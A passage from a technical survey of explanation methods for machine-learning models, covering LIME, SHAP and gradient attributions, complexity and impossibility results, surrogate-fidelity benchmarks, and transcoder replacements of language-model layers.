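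| Integrated gradients | Multiplies the whole input by a random number from 0 to 1 | Slopes |
| Gradient × input | Multiplies the whole input by a number very close to 1 | Slopes |

Several popular methods don't fit this description, including Grad-CAM, which makes heat maps for image networks. The methods that do fit it often disagree about the same prediction because, according to Han and colleagues, they approximate the model over different neighbourhoods with different losses.

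They also prove what they call a no-free-lunch theorem. However well a simple model matches the black box in one neighbourhood, it does badly in another, by an amount that depends on how far the black box is from the closest simple model. On the fraud network, every linear model is off by at least 1.5 in log-odds somewhere. This is because the network gives −1 at the corners (0, 0) and (1, 1) and +2 at the other two, while a linear model must have the same total over each pair of opposite corners. The local explanation at (0.9, 0.1) matches the network exactly on its own side of the line, but at (0.1, 0.9) it is off by 4.8, predicting log-odds of −3.4 where the network gives 1.4.

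The theorem does not apply when the black box is itself a simple model of the allowed kind. Han and colleagues use this exception as a test for choosing a method. If the model is linear, the explanation should recover its weights. They ran the test on a linear regression that predicted life expectancy in different countries from World Health Organization data. Gradients and SmoothGrad recovered the weights. LIME, Kernel SHAP, occlusion, integrated gradients and gradient × input returned each weight multiplied by the value of the input. The results were the same for a logistic regression on credit applications.

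On this basis they recommend gradients, SmoothGrad or C-LIME for continuous inputs, and LIME, SHAP or occlusion for inputs that are either present or absent. The advice is reasonable for someone who wants to know the slopes. It seems less compelling for someone who wants to know how a case differs from the average, since a weight multiplied by an input comes closer to measuring that. A method that passes the test may also still perform poorly on a network that no linear model can match.

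In their last experiment, they compared the methods by explaining 100 predictions of a network trained on the life-expectancy data, altering the inputs that each method had ranked as least important, and measuring how much the output changed. If a ranking is good, the output should change very little. LIME, Kernel SHAP, occlusion, integrated gradients and gradient × input did best when they set the inputs to zero, while gradients and SmoothGrad did best when they added random noise. Each group did best on the kind of alteration it used to build its explanations, so the choice of alteration largely determines which methods win such a test.

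## Mathematical results on explaining linear models and networks

Small worked examples show that explanation methods can disagree about the same network, but they don't show whether a better method would fix the problem. To address that question, computer scientists have used proofs to study how much computation it takes to answer a question about a model's decision, and how much one explanation can reveal about a model even if it is computed perfectly.

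### How much computation an answer takes

In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, Pablo Barceló and three colleagues proposed that one class of models is more interpretable than another, with respect to a given question, if answering that question takes less computation. They imagine a journal that uses a machine to accept or reject papers. A rejected author might ask for the smallest change that would get the paper accepted, or for a few facts that were enough to reject it regardless of the rest, such as having more than 10 pages in a font smaller than 11 point.

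To make this exact, they assume that every input is a yes or a no (1 or 0) and that the model either accepts or rejects. A linear classifier accepts when a weighted sum of the inputs reaches a threshold. Logistic regression with a cut-off at a probability of 0.5 is a classifier of this kind, because $\sigma(z)$ is at least 0.5 exactly when $z$ is at least 0. They then study three main questions:

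- **Minimum change:** can flipping at most $k$ inputs reverse the decision?
- **Minimum sufficient reason:** is there a set of at most $k$ inputs whose current values guarantee the decision, whatever values the others take?
- **Counting completions:** if we fix some of the inputs, how many ways of filling in the rest does the model accept?

Suppose a lender accepts an applicant if $5x_1 + 3x_2 + x_3 \ge 4$, where each input is 0 or 1. An applicant with all three inputs equal to 1 scores 9 and is accepted. The first input is a sufficient reason, since it contributes 5 even if the other two are 0. At least two inputs have to flip to get a rejection. Flipping $x_1$ alone leaves a score of 4, which is still enough, but flipping $x_1$ and $x_3$ leaves 3. If we fix $x_1 = 0$ and count the ways to fill in the other two inputs, the lender accepts only one of the four.

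A program can answer the first two questions for any linear classifier by sorting its inputs by their effect on the score. Flipping the applicant's inputs would lower the score by 5, 3 and 1. To find the minimum change, the program flips inputs in that order until the score is below 4. To find the minimum sufficient reason, it starts from the lowest possible score, 0, and fixes inputs in the same order until the lowest possible score reaches 4. Sorting is enough because each input has the same effect on the score whatever the others are, so the program doesn't need to try combinations.

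With a neural network, it can be hard to tell whether any change to a rejected input would get it accepted. When inputs are 0 or 1, the ReLU expression $\max(0, a + b - 1)$ equals 1 only when $a$ and $b$ both do, and $1 - a$ means "not $a$". An engineer can combine these pieces into a network that accepts exactly the solutions to a logic puzzle, such as an exam timetable with no clashes. Finding out whether any change would get a rejected timetable accepted then means finding out whether the puzzle has a solution, and no known method can do that quickly for every puzzle. Trying every combination of 50 inputs at a million per second would take about 36 years.

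Barceló and colleagues' results for the two classes are:

| Question | Linear classifier | ReLU network |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum change | Polynomial | NP-complete |
| Check whether a given set is a sufficient reason | Polynomial | coNP-complete |
| Minimum sufficient reason | Polynomial | $\Sigma_2^p$-complete |
| Counting completions | #P-complete | #P-complete |

"Polynomial" means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size. For an NP-complete problem, a "yes" is easy to verify given a solution, but finding a solution seems to take exponentially long in the worst case. For a coNP-complete problem, a "no" is easy to verify, here by showing a completion that reverses the decision. $\Sigma_2^p$-complete problems are probably harder still. To find a minimum sufficient reason for a network, a program has to search through sets of inputs, and checking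 even one of those sets is coNP-complete. A #P-complete problem involves counting solutions, which is at least as hard as finding out whether there is one. These comparisons rest on conjectures such as P ≠ NP, which most computer scientists believe but nobody has proved.

The tie on counting has limited practical importance, because running either kind of model on 10,000 random completions estimates the share it accepts to within about one percentage point, and few people need the exact number. Sampling helps less with the other questions, because a single completion outside the sample can invalidate a guarantee.

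For decision trees, the other standard example of a readable model, minimum change and counting are easy, but finding a minimum sufficient reason is NP-complete. Trees are therefore more interpretable than networks under this framework, but it gives no overall ranking of trees and linear models. A finer analysis by Barceló and colleagues suggests that shallow networks are more interpretable than deep ones.

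These worst-case results show that questions about some networks are hard to answer. A network trained on loan data may be much easier to analyze than one built to encode a timetable. The difficulty also depends on the number of inputs. Ten yes/no inputs have only 1,024 combinations, so a laptop can check them all, whatever the network's structure.

The framework also doesn't consider whether a person could understand the answer. The minimum sufficient reason for a linear model with a million inputs might contain 300,000 of them. A program could find it quickly, so the model would count as interpretable, but nobody could take in the explanation. Barceló and colleagues say they don't claim to have found the right notion of interpretability. They do show that a program can quickly and exactly answer a borrower's question "what would I have to change?" for a linear model, and that no method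 can do this for all networks unless P = NP.

### Questions about the whole model

Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024), in *Local vs. Global Interpretability*, extended the framework from single decisions to whole models. A global sufficient reason is a set of inputs that determines the decision for every applicant, so the other inputs never affect it. Finding the smallest such set is coNP-complete for linear models, even though the local version is polynomial. For decision trees, the global problem is polynomial and the local one is NP-complete. The global problem is also easier than the local one for networks, but it is still hard because it includes determining whether the network's answer ever changes.

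The difficulty comes from the threshold, although the coefficients of a linear model apply to everyone. Under the lender's rule, each of the three inputs matters for some applicant. For instance, an applicant with only $x_2$ scores 3, and adding $x_3$ gets them accepted. If the lender raises the threshold from 4 to 5, however, $x_2$ and $x_3$ together reach only 4. The decision then depends on $x_1$ alone, even though the coefficients of $x_2$ and $x_3$ are still 3 and 1.

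If all the weights are positive and the threshold is $T$, an input with weight $w$ can change the output exactly when some combination of the other weights adds up to at least $T - w$ but less than $T$. Checking whether such a combination exists is a version of the subset-sum problem, which is hard when there are many weights with many digits. If the weights have only a few digits, a program can go through the possible totals instead of the possible combinations, which makes the problem manageable.

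The result therefore weakens the case for logistic regression's interpretability less than the phrase "hard to interpret globally" suggests. Changing any feature with a nonzero coefficient changes the log-odds for everyone. A reader who sees the predicted probability doesn't have to solve a subset-sum problem, but one who sees only the decision to accept or reject may have to.

Additive models replace each straight line in a logistic regression with a curve, and people usually count them as readable. Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz (2025), in *Additive Models Explained*, tested that reputation for three ways of building the curves: splines, which are smooth curves made of polynomial pieces; a separate neural network for each input; and a separate set of decision trees for each input. They also varied the kind of input. Their main results for inputs that take only a few values and for continuous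 inputs are:

| Question | Few values, any curves | Continuous, splines | Continuous, networks or trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum sufficient reason | Polynomial | Polynomial | coNP-hard |
| Minimum change | Polynomial | Polynomial | NP-complete |
| Can one input ever affect the decision? | coNP-complete | Polynomial | coNP-complete |
| SHAP values for the score | Polynomial | Polynomial | #P-complete |
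| SHAP values for the decision | #P-complete | #P-complete | #P-complete |

To find a sufficient reason, a program needs the highest and lowest point of each curve. If an input has five possible values, the program can try them all, and if the curve is a spline, it can use calculus. But a deep network with a single input can produce a curve with so many bends that the lowest point is hard to find. An additive model built from networks may therefore be hard to analyse exactly, even though a person can look at a plot of each curve. This hardness again concerns the worst case. A curve that looks smooth when plotted is unlikely to have a deep, narrow dip, although the plot doesn't rule one out.

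The table also helps answer the objection that Barceló and colleagues studied only yes/no inputs. Logistic regression is an additive model whose curves are straight lines, so the polynomial-time entries for splines also apply to it when the inputs are continuous.

The last two rows show that a score is much easier to explain than a decision. Suppose each of the lender's three inputs is 1 for half of all applicants, independently of the others. For the applicant with three 1s, the SHAP values of the score are half of each coefficient, or 2.5, 1.5 and 0.5. The SHAP values of the accept-or-reject decision are 5/24, 2/24 and 2/24. The second and third inputs get equal credit, although one coefficient is three times the other. This is correct because the lender's rule amounts to "accept if $x_1$, or if both $x_2$ and $x_3$". But a reader can't see this from the coefficients, and computing a decision's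 SHAP values exactly becomes impractical for models with many inputs and precise weights.

### What LIME recovers from a linear function

An explanation that is quick to compute may still give little information. One basic test of an explanation method is whether it explains a linear function correctly, since anyone can check the result against the known coefficients.

Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Explaining the Explainer*, gave the first proof of this kind for LIME, using a slightly simplified form of the version for data in tables. That version divides each input into four ranges with equal shares of the data. It generates random cases, records for each input whether the case falls in the same range as the person whose prediction it is explaining, and fits a weighted linear model to those records. If the black box is linear, $f(x) = a_1x_1 + \dots + a_dx_d + b$, then with enough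 samples the coefficient that LIME reports for input $j$ gets close to

$$\beta_j = -\frac{\theta_j}{\alpha_j(1 - \alpha_j)}\,a_j.$$

Here $\alpha_j$ is the weighted share of cases that fall in the person's range, and $\theta_j$ depends on where that range lies. The fraction, with its minus sign, simplifies to the input's average inside the person's range minus its average outside. So LIME returns the true slope multiplied by this difference.

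An input that the model ignores has a slope of zero and gets a coefficient of zero, apart from sampling noise. This guarantee would rule out some badly behaved methods. But the multiplier between slope and coefficient differs from input to input. Garreau and von Luxburg tried the function $10x_1 - 10x_2$ with eight further inputs that had no effect. LIME correctly gave those eight coefficients of about zero, but it gave $x_1$ a coefficient of 11.4 and $x_2$ one of −4.1, although the two slopes have the same size. When they reduced the kernel width from 1 to 0.53, the coefficient of $x_2$ became zero. This can happen when an input's value is in one of the two middle ranges and is further from the overall average than the midpoint of that range is. At a certain kernel width, the weighted average inside the range then equals the one outside, making the coefficient zero.

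The multiplier can also be negative. If a model's score rises with income and an applicant is in the lowest quarter of incomes, the average inside that range is below the average outside it, so LIME reports a negative coefficient for income. This is correct if read as "having an income in this range lowers the score", but reading it as a slope would wrongly suggest that the score falls as income rises.

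In a follow-up, *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (2020), the same two researchers proved that the standard LIME program also gives coefficients proportional to those of a linear model and ignores inputs the model doesn't use. The explanation depends only on which range each of a person's input values falls into, so it stays the same until a value crosses into another range, and can then change completely. For models built from rectangular regions, such as decision trees, the researchers found artefacts that could mislead a reader.

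Similar results hold for text and images. *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (2020) shows that, for a linear model, LIME gives each word a score of about 1.36 times its coefficient times its TF-IDF value, which is high for words that are frequent in the document but rare elsewhere. This agrees with Han and colleagues' experiment, which recovered weights multiplied by inputs. *What does LIME really see in images?* (2021) finds that LIME gives sensible explanations for linear models and that its scores for smooth models resemble integrated gradients summed over each image patch.

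These guarantees are reassuring about LIME but have little bearing on networks. Someone with a linear model can read its coefficients and doesn't need LIME. For a network, the proofs help only if the network is close to linear across all the cases that LIME weights heavily, and a LIME explanation by itself doesn't show whether it is.

### When an explanation rules anything out

In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Eric Günther and four colleagues, including von Luxburg, looked for a test that would also work for complex models. They assume that, before getting an explanation, a person knows the model's prediction at one point $x_0$ and knows that the model belongs to some class $\mathcal{F}$, such as all decision trees with at most three levels. The explanation should narrow down the remaining possibilities. If almost any model in the class could have produced the same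 explanation, the person has learned almost nothing about the actual model.

Counting the remaining functions doesn't work, since there are usually infinitely many before and after. Günther and colleagues use Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a set of functions can fit random noise. Choose $n$ points at random, toss a coin to label each one +1 or −1, and find the function in the set that matches the labels best. The complexity is the average quality of that best match:

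$$R_n(\mathcal{F}) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,\sup_{f \in \mathcal{F}} \frac{\sigma_1 f(x_1) + \dots + \sigma_n f(x_n)}{n}\right],$$

where $\sigma_i$ is the label of point $x_i$ and $\mathbb{E}$ averages over both the choice of points and the coin tosses. *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008) explains that a high value means the functions are flexible enough to fit labels with no pattern in them.

With two points, the set of all functions with values between −1 and 1 has complexity 1, because for any pair of labels some function matches both perfectly. The set of constant functions in that range has complexity ½, because a constant can match two equal labels perfectly but gets an average of 0 on two different labels. A set with just one function has complexity 0, because its matches and mismatches cancel on average. For linear functions with bounded weights, *Learning with Explanation Constraints*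 (2023) notes that the complexity falls in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$ as the number of points $n$ grows.

An explanation is *informative* if the functions that agree with both the prediction and the explanation have a strictly lower Rademacher complexity than those that agree with the prediction alone. An explanation can therefore be perfectly faithful but uninformative. For example, "The model gave you a score of 0.8 because the model gives you a score of 0.8" is true, but it rules out no functions that the prediction hadn't already ruled out.

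For a linear model, the gradient is as informative as an explanation can be. The gradient and the prediction at $x_0$ together determine the whole function, so the set of possible functions shrinks to one and its complexity drops to 0.

If all we know is that the model is differentiable and stays between −1 and 1, its gradient at $x_0$ is uninformative, in that knowing it does not reduce our ability to fit random labels at all. In the proof, we take the function that best fits random labels at $n$ points and bend it in a tiny neighbourhood of $x_0$ until it has the required gradient there. The labelled points are almost certainly outside that neighbourhood, so the fit is just as good as before.

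This may sound like a complaint about absurdly wild functions, but Günther and colleagues prove the same for functions that stay within a small distance of a straight line. Consider

$$f(x) = x + 0.001\sin(10{,}000x).$$

The function $x + 0.001\sin(10{,}000x)$ never differs from $x$ by more than 0.001, and the two look the same on a graph. Its slope, however, is $1 + 10\cos(10{,}000x)$, which swings between −9 and 11. An applicant could therefore get a strongly negative gradient for an input that in practice raises the score.

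SHAP fails the test when the model could be a decision tree of any depth, even though averaging the model's output over large parts of the data should make it harder to fool. The SHAP values at $x_0$ depend only on the model's average output and on its outputs at points that share at least one coordinate with $x_0$. A deep enough tree can put each randomly labelled point in its own tiny box, containing no points that share a coordinate with $x_0$, and match the label there. It can then set its outputs elsewhere to produce whatever SHAP values are required.

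The same holds for an additive model whose curves are trees of unlimited depth, even though SHAP returns exactly the height of each curve at $x_0$ minus the curve's average. This is a good reason to show people the curves of an additive model rather than a list of SHAP values. The list gives only one point on each curve, and a curve with no limit on its jumps could have any shape elsewhere.

Correlated inputs cause another problem for SHAP. Even if two inputs are equal for every real person, SHAP in its usual form runs the model on invented people for whom the two inputs differ. Günther and colleagues give an example in which changing the model's predictions only for those invented people can produce any desired SHAP values without changing any prediction on real data.

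They also tested two kinds of explanation that work with decisions. An anchor is a rule such as "income above 30,000 and no missed payments" together with the share of people meeting it who get the same decision. A counterfactual is an alternative input that would get a different decision. The results for all four are:

| Explanation | Uninformative if the model could be | What makes it informative |
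|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Any differentiable function, or any within a small distance of a linear one | Limits on both slope and curvature |
| SHAP | A decision tree of any depth | A limit on the tree's depth |
| Anchor | A decision tree of any depth, if the rule has exceptions | A limit on depth, or a rule without exceptions |
| Counterfactual | A tree of any depth or any continuous function, if a closer counterfactual may exist | A limit on depth or steepness, or proof that none is closer |

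Limiting the slope isn't enough for gradient explanations, because the slope could still change abruptly next to $x_0$. An explanation can instead come with a guarantee about how much the gradient can vary within a certain radius, which avoids having to assume that the whole model is smooth.

For the network that computes fraud log-odds of $-1 + 3|x_1 - x_2|$, the applicant at (0.9, 0.1) has log-odds of 1.4 and a gradient of (+3, −3). If the applicant is also guaranteed that the gradient stays the same up to a distance of 0.57, they can work out that the nearest point with log-odds of zero is $1.4/(3\sqrt{2}) = 0.33$ away, at about (0.67, 0.33), and that no smaller change would clear them. Without the radius, they would not know whether the gradient stayed the same as far as that point.

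The most useful entries in the table are those that work for models of any complexity, namely an anchor without exceptions and a counterfactual with proof that none is closer. They are very close to Barceló and colleagues' sufficient reason and minimum change, which can be computed quickly for a linear classifier but are NP-complete or harder to compute for a network. So nobody knows how to efficiently compute, in general, the explanations that people could learn something from about an arbitrary network, and the explanations that are quick to compute require an assumption about the network that someone has to justify.

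How far this applies to trained networks is less certain, because a network that has learned from real data may be much smoother than the worst function its architecture can represent. Günther and colleagues cite work showing that accurate image classifiers can have low curvature. Gradients would then carry some information, but the test only detects whether the complexity falls, not by how much. In ReLU networks, the slopes are constant within a patch but can jump at its edge, so an applicant needs to know how far away the edge is.

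Another objection is that a local explanation is meant to account for one decision, so it seems unfair to fault it for revealing little about the rest of the model. Günther and colleagues reply that the methods probe the model at other points, so their results should be informative about those points. I think a practical reply is stronger. People ask for explanations because they want to know what would happen if something were different, which is a question about other points.

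The negative results hold even when a well-intentioned developer computes every SHAP value exactly. They don't cover how people read explanations, but better presentation can't supply information that an explanation doesn't contain. Günther and colleagues conclude that current local explanations are unsuitable for auditing and regulation unless the developer can show that the model is simple or that the explanation is stable for nearby inputs.

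Pooling many explanations might help when each carries a little information. In *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024) prove upper and lower bounds on how many queries users or an outside auditor need when they collect decisions and explanations from a provider they don't trust and check them for consistency. Even a successful audit would show only that the explanations fit the model's behaviour, and people would still have to find out whether the explanations answer their questions.

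### Attributions that have to add up

Günther and colleagues ask whether an explanation carries any information at all. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) ask whether people can use it to answer a specific question, such as whether raising an input slightly would raise or lower the score. Their theorem covers every attribution method with two particular properties, including SHAP and integrated gradients.

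The first property, completeness, means that the attributions add up to the change in output from the baseline (for SHAP, from the average output). The second, linearity, means that if the model is a sum of separate curves, each input's attribution must be what it would be if its own curve were the entire model.

Both properties sound desirable, and people often cite them as reasons to trust a method. A model with one input shows what goes wrong. Let the baseline be 0 and the applicant's value 2, and compare

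$$f(x) = \tfrac{1}{2}x \qquad\text{and}\qquad g(x) = \max(0, x) - 2\max(0, x - 1.5).$$

Both functions give 0 at the baseline and 1 at the applicant's value, so any complete method has to give the input an attribution of 1 in both. But $f$ is rising at 2, while $g$ peaks at 1.5 and is falling at 2. An applicant who saw the attribution couldn't tell whether to raise or lower the input. Linearity extends the problem to models with many inputs, because adding any functions of the other inputs doesn't change this attribution. With SHAP, the two functions would also need the same average over the population, which we can arrange by adding a few more bends.

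Bilodeau and colleagues state the general result as a hypothesis test. A user must decide from the attributions alone which of two descriptions, such as "rising" or "falling", fits the model near $x$. The test has a success rate for each description, measured on the model where the user does worst. Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for both. They prove that no way of reading complete and linear attributions can guarantee a better result than random guessing if the class of models is rich enough to contain functions like $g$ and the baseline puts some weight outside the neighbourhood of $x$. ReLU networks of reasonable size meet the first condition, and the usual baselines, such as an all-black image, meet the second.

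An attribution of zero also doesn't imply that the model ignores the input, because a rise in the model's output between the baseline and the applicant's value can cancel a fall. Bilodeau and colleagues point to a study of clinical trials that treated eligibility criteria with Shapley values near zero as having no effect on patients' survival. The criteria may have had no effect, but the Shapley values alone weren't enough to establish that.

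The plain gradient is more reliable for questions about very small changes because it gives the slope at the point itself. SHAP and integrated gradients can be wrong even about these changes because they also depend on the model's behaviour at a baseline that may be far away, though using a baseline makes them seem more thorough than a gradient.

The theorem doesn't apply to linear models, because dividing an integrated-gradients attribution by the input's distance from the baseline recovers the coefficient. A network that is nearly linear between the baseline and the applicant would behave in much the same way. The theorem concerns guarantees across a whole class of models, and it doesn't rule out that attributions usually give the correct direction of a feature's effect for the networks people train. Bilodeau and colleagues partly address this possibility by showing that the methods also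 fail on average over a family of polynomial models, and by running experiments on real datasets.

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) argues that attributions can fail even for extremely simple functions when a group of inputs acts together. For example, a score might be 1 when two inputs are both present and 0 otherwise. Removing either input lowers the score from 1 to 0, so each seems to deserve a credit of 1, but the two credits would then add up to 2. The paper proposes scoring groups of inputs rather than single ones.

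Bilodeau and colleagues recommend a more direct approach, deciding exactly what the question is and then running the model enough times to answer it. In the fraud network, the log-odds are 1.4, 1.1 and 0.8 when the applicant's tax-return income is 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. These three runs answer the applicant's question about this input without an attribution method. For one or two inputs, there seems to be little reason to prefer SHAP. But the number of runs grows exponentially with the number of inputs that might matter in combination, so with 50 inputs the applicant again faces the minimum-change problem, which is easy for a logistic regression and NP-complete for a network.

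## How closely surrogates match the models they stand for

The hardness proofs concern worst cases, and networks trained on real data may be easier to imitate. Researchers have measured how closely surrogates match models trained on tabular data and, more recently, language models, whose surrogates can have millions of parts.

### Small models on 90 datasets

A benchmark on 90 public datasets compared black boxes, white boxes and surrogates on yes-or-no questions. The black boxes were neural networks with one hidden layer, random forests (which combine many decision trees) and support vector machines (which separate the two classes with a curved boundary). A logistic regression with more than 50 coefficients also counted as a black box, in keeping with Lipton's view that a large linear model can be opaque. The white boxes were decision trees, rule lists and logistic regressions with at most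 seven leaves, rules or coefficients. Seven is a traditional estimate of how many items people can hold in short-term memory. The surrogates had the same size limit but learned from the predictions of the best black box instead of the true answers.

The best black box beat the best white box on 62 of the 90 datasets (69%). The score was F1, which penalises both false alarms and missed cases. Most of the gaps were small, though each type of model was far ahead on a few datasets. The black box's lead tended to be larger when a straight boundary separated the classes poorly and smaller when much of the data was irrelevant to the question.

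On the datasets where the black box was ahead, the surrogates did better than the white boxes trained directly on the data (p = 7.7 × 10⁻⁵). On the rest, there was no significant difference (p = 0.20). The likely reason for the surrogates' advantage is that they learned from the black box's predictions, which filter out noise. If two nearly identical patients have different outcomes by chance, the black box will probably give both the same prediction, and a tree trained to copy it won't use one of its seven leaves to separate them.

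The comparison favours the surrogates in two ways, however. First, the benchmark picked the best of each group by its score on the test data, and with five kinds of surrogate but only three kinds of white box, the surrogates had more chances to score well by chance. Second, a dataset was more likely to count as one where the black box was ahead if the white box happened to do badly on the test cases, which also made the surrogates look better by comparison. This second problem doesn't affect the result for all 90 datasets together, where the surrogates were still ahead (p = 0.003), though only slightly.

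The benchmark gives people choosing a model a good reason to try a small one first. It is much weaker evidence about how well surrogates explain a black box, because it measured how often they matched the true answers, not how often they agreed with the black box. Suppose a black box is right about 90% of applicants and its surrogate about 85%. If the surrogate makes all the black box's mistakes plus some of its own, the two agree on 95% of applicants. If they never make the same mistake, they agree on only 75%, and for the other 25% the surrogate would explain the opposite decision.

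A lender who is happy with the surrogate's accuracy could use it to make decisions instead of the black box. The surrogate's faithfulness to the black box would then no longer matter.

### The linearity score

*Faithful to What?* (Eshbaugh, 2025) measured both fidelity and accuracy for networks that predict a number. A network's linearity score is the fidelity ($R^2$) of the linear model that matches it most closely. A network that behaves exactly like a linear regression scores 1. The small fraud network would score 0 because its best linear surrogate was flat.

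Eshbaugh also trained an ordinary linear regression on the true answers. The last three columns below give the $R^2$ of each model's predictions against those answers:

| Dataset | Linearity score | Linear regression | Network | Linear surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial | −0.01 | −0.01 | 0.98 | −0.01 |
| Medical insurance costs | 0.92 | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.67 |

The artificial data followed the curve $y = x\sin x$ with some noise, for $x$ between −4 and 4. The curve is symmetrical about zero, so the best straight line through it is flat, and the surrogate is useless. The low linearity score shows this.

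On the insurance data, the surrogate predicted costs worse than a plain linear regression did, despite a linearity score of 0.92, which suggests high fidelity. A linear surrogate was bound to lose something, however high its fidelity, because the network's advantage over linear regression consists of patterns that no linear model can capture.

That explains why the surrogate couldn't do better than 0.78, but not why it fell further, to 0.67. If all the models used the same data for fitting and scoring, the drop of 0.11 would be the part of the network's error that a linear model could predict. The network's total error is only 0.13, so a linear correction would remove about 85% of it. A well-trained network shouldn't make errors that are so easy to correct. The drop probably comes more from a problem with this network, or from chance in a small test set, than from a general weakness of surrogates.

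Even at a score of 0.92, the surrogate's typical error is $\sqrt{0.08}$, or about 28%, of the standard deviation of the network's predictions. If the predicted costs have a standard deviation of \$10,000, the surrogate is typically off by about \$2,800.

Eshbaugh's last experiment trained a network on California house prices, using the middle 80% of homes by income, and also tested it on the lowest and highest 10%. The linearity score was 0.289 in the lowest-income group and about 0.65 in the middle and highest groups. The surrogate's error was 0.199 larger than the network's in the middle group but 0.086 smaller in the highest. So the surrogate matched the network about equally well in these two groups, even though its predictions were clearly less accurate than the network's in one and more accurate in the other.

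Three small datasets can show that this happens, but not how often. It's mainly a problem for people who use a surrogate to learn about insurance costs or house prices, since a surrogate meant to explain the network should copy the network's mistakes too.

### Size, fidelity and coverage

A surrogate can match a black box more closely if it is larger or covers a smaller range of inputs. Poyiadzi and colleagues call this range the surrogate's coverage. In their example, a decision tree with seven leaves agreed with the black box on 92% of a grid of points spanning the data. They point out that on a smaller part of the grid, a tree with seven leaves could do at least as well, or one with fewer leaves could reach 92%.

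They saw the same pattern when they fitted logistic regressions to a black box trained on diabetes data. As they shrank the region around one patient, the surrogates generally agreed better with the black box without needing more coefficients. On a simpler dataset, they fitted 500 surrogates for each size of region, each to a fresh random sample of 200 points. Agreement was lower on average for larger regions and varied more between samples.

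We can also keep the coverage fixed and let the surrogate grow. Sokol and Flach studied trees that predict what an image classifier will do when parts of a photograph are hidden. A tree with one leaf for each combination of hidden parts is certain to match the classifier on all of them. That takes 1,024 leaves for a photograph with 10 parts, and 2,048 for their photograph of an Eskimo dog, which had 11.

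A smaller tree can still be much more accurate than LIME's linear model. Across 100 photographs, the linear model's typical error in the probability of the top class was about 19 percentage points, while the error for trees with about 56% of the maximum depth was about 8 points. For a photograph with 11 parts, such a tree has roughly six questions in a row and up to 64 leaves.

LIME keeps its surrogates small by covering only the neighbourhood of one case, and the hope is that a linear model will be accurate enough there. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos (2026), in *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees*, tested this on a network with four hidden layers, which they trained on eight datasets. They also tried two more flexible surrogates, an ordinary decision tree and a "neural" decision tree. The table shows the average fidelity of each, as the $R^2$ between the surrogate's outputs and the network's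 on altered copies of the input:

| Dataset | Linear model | Decision tree | Neural decision tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 0.243 | 0.440 | 0.577 |
| California Housing | 0.297 | 0.890 | 0.960 |
| Wine | 0.321 | 0.395 | 0.518 |
| Covertype | 0.362 | 0.556 | 0.632 |
| Breast Cancer | 0.527 | 0.686 | 0.785 |
| Iris | 0.554 | 0.777 | 0.860 |
| Ames Housing | 0.865 | 0.506 | 0.713 |
| Diabetes | 0.886 | 0.562 | 0.920 |

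On six of the eight datasets, the linear model accounted for less than 60% of the variation in the network's output, even within one neighbourhood. This weakens the case for reading LIME's coefficients like those of a logistic regression. A ReLU network is exactly linear within each of its patches, but that doesn't help much if a neighbourhood of practical size spans many patches.

The neural tree had the highest fidelity on seven of the datasets, but it is harder to read than its name suggests. An ordinary tree tests whether an input $x$ is above a threshold $t$ and sends the case entirely down one branch or the other, a result we can write as +1 or −1. A neural tree replaces this with $\tanh(\gamma(x - t))$, which rises gradually from −1 to +1 as $x$ increases. Training starts with an ordinary tree and then adjusts all the thresholds and leaf values together.

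The number $\gamma$ controls how sharply the neural tree splits cases at each threshold, and Bouyahia and Kalogeratos set it to 1 in their experiments. If an input that ranges from 0 to 1 is 0.5 above the threshold, the split gives +1 in the ordinary tree but $\tanh(0.5) = 0.46$ in the neural tree. Each case therefore ends up partly in several leaves, and the prediction is a mixture of them. A person can still trace a path from the top of the tree to a leaf, as Bouyahia and Kalogeratos maintain, but the path no longer determines the prediction. They describe the surrogate as a neural network with two hidden layers, so it gets some of its extra fidelity by becoming more like the model it is supposed to explain.

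The neural tree's explanations were also less repeatable on some datasets. On Digits, explanations of the same case from repeated runs had an average similarity of 0.82 for the neural tree and 0.98 for the linear model. An average of 1 would mean that the scores always had the same proportions. On Ames Housing, the linear model matched the original model more closely than either kind of tree did, so a more flexible surrogate isn't always a closer match.

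### Replacing the layers of a language model

A language model has to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in any text, so a decision tree with seven leaves could not imitate one. Researchers have instead tried to replace the model's parts with more readable ones.

Most language models alternate between attention layers, which move information from one token to another, and MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers, which process the information at each token, much like the hidden layers of an ordinary network. A single unit in an MLP layer often responds to several unrelated concepts, so no single label describes it.

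A transcoder is a surrogate for an MLP layer. It has many more units than the layer it imitates, but only a few of them are active at a time. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda explored the method in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024), on models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. If $x$ is what the layer receives and $y$ is what it outputs, a transcoder can compute

$$a = \text{JumpReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x), \qquad \hat y = W_{\text{dec}}\,a.$$

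JumpReLU returns a number unchanged if it is above a threshold and zero otherwise. The entries of $a$ are called features. Training adjusts the weights to bring $\hat y$ close to $y$ while keeping most features at zero.

Researchers name a feature based on the passages that activate it most strongly and the tokens it makes more likely. Some features respond to one word, some respond to a topic, and some push the model towards a particular output. The names can be rough. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) put one feature in a group for "Michael Jordan" although it responds more strongly to the word "synergy".

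Their work at the AI company Anthropic used cross-layer transcoders, in which a feature reads from one layer but can contribute to the output of that layer and every later one. They trained them for a small 18-layer model and for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model. These are the figures for the largest version of each:

| | 18-layer model | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| Features | 10 million | 30 million |
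| Active features per token, on average | 88 | 235 |
| Reconstruction error | 11.5% | 21.7% |

Ameisen and colleagues build a replacement model by keeping the attention layers and replacing every MLP layer's output with the transcoder's. For the 18-layer model, the replacement's top next-token prediction matched the original's 50% of the time. The test excluded tokens that the original model predicted incorrectly, which may have been harder to match, and tokens it predicted with more than 80% confidence, which were probably easier. The match rate on ordinary text could therefore be higher or lower.

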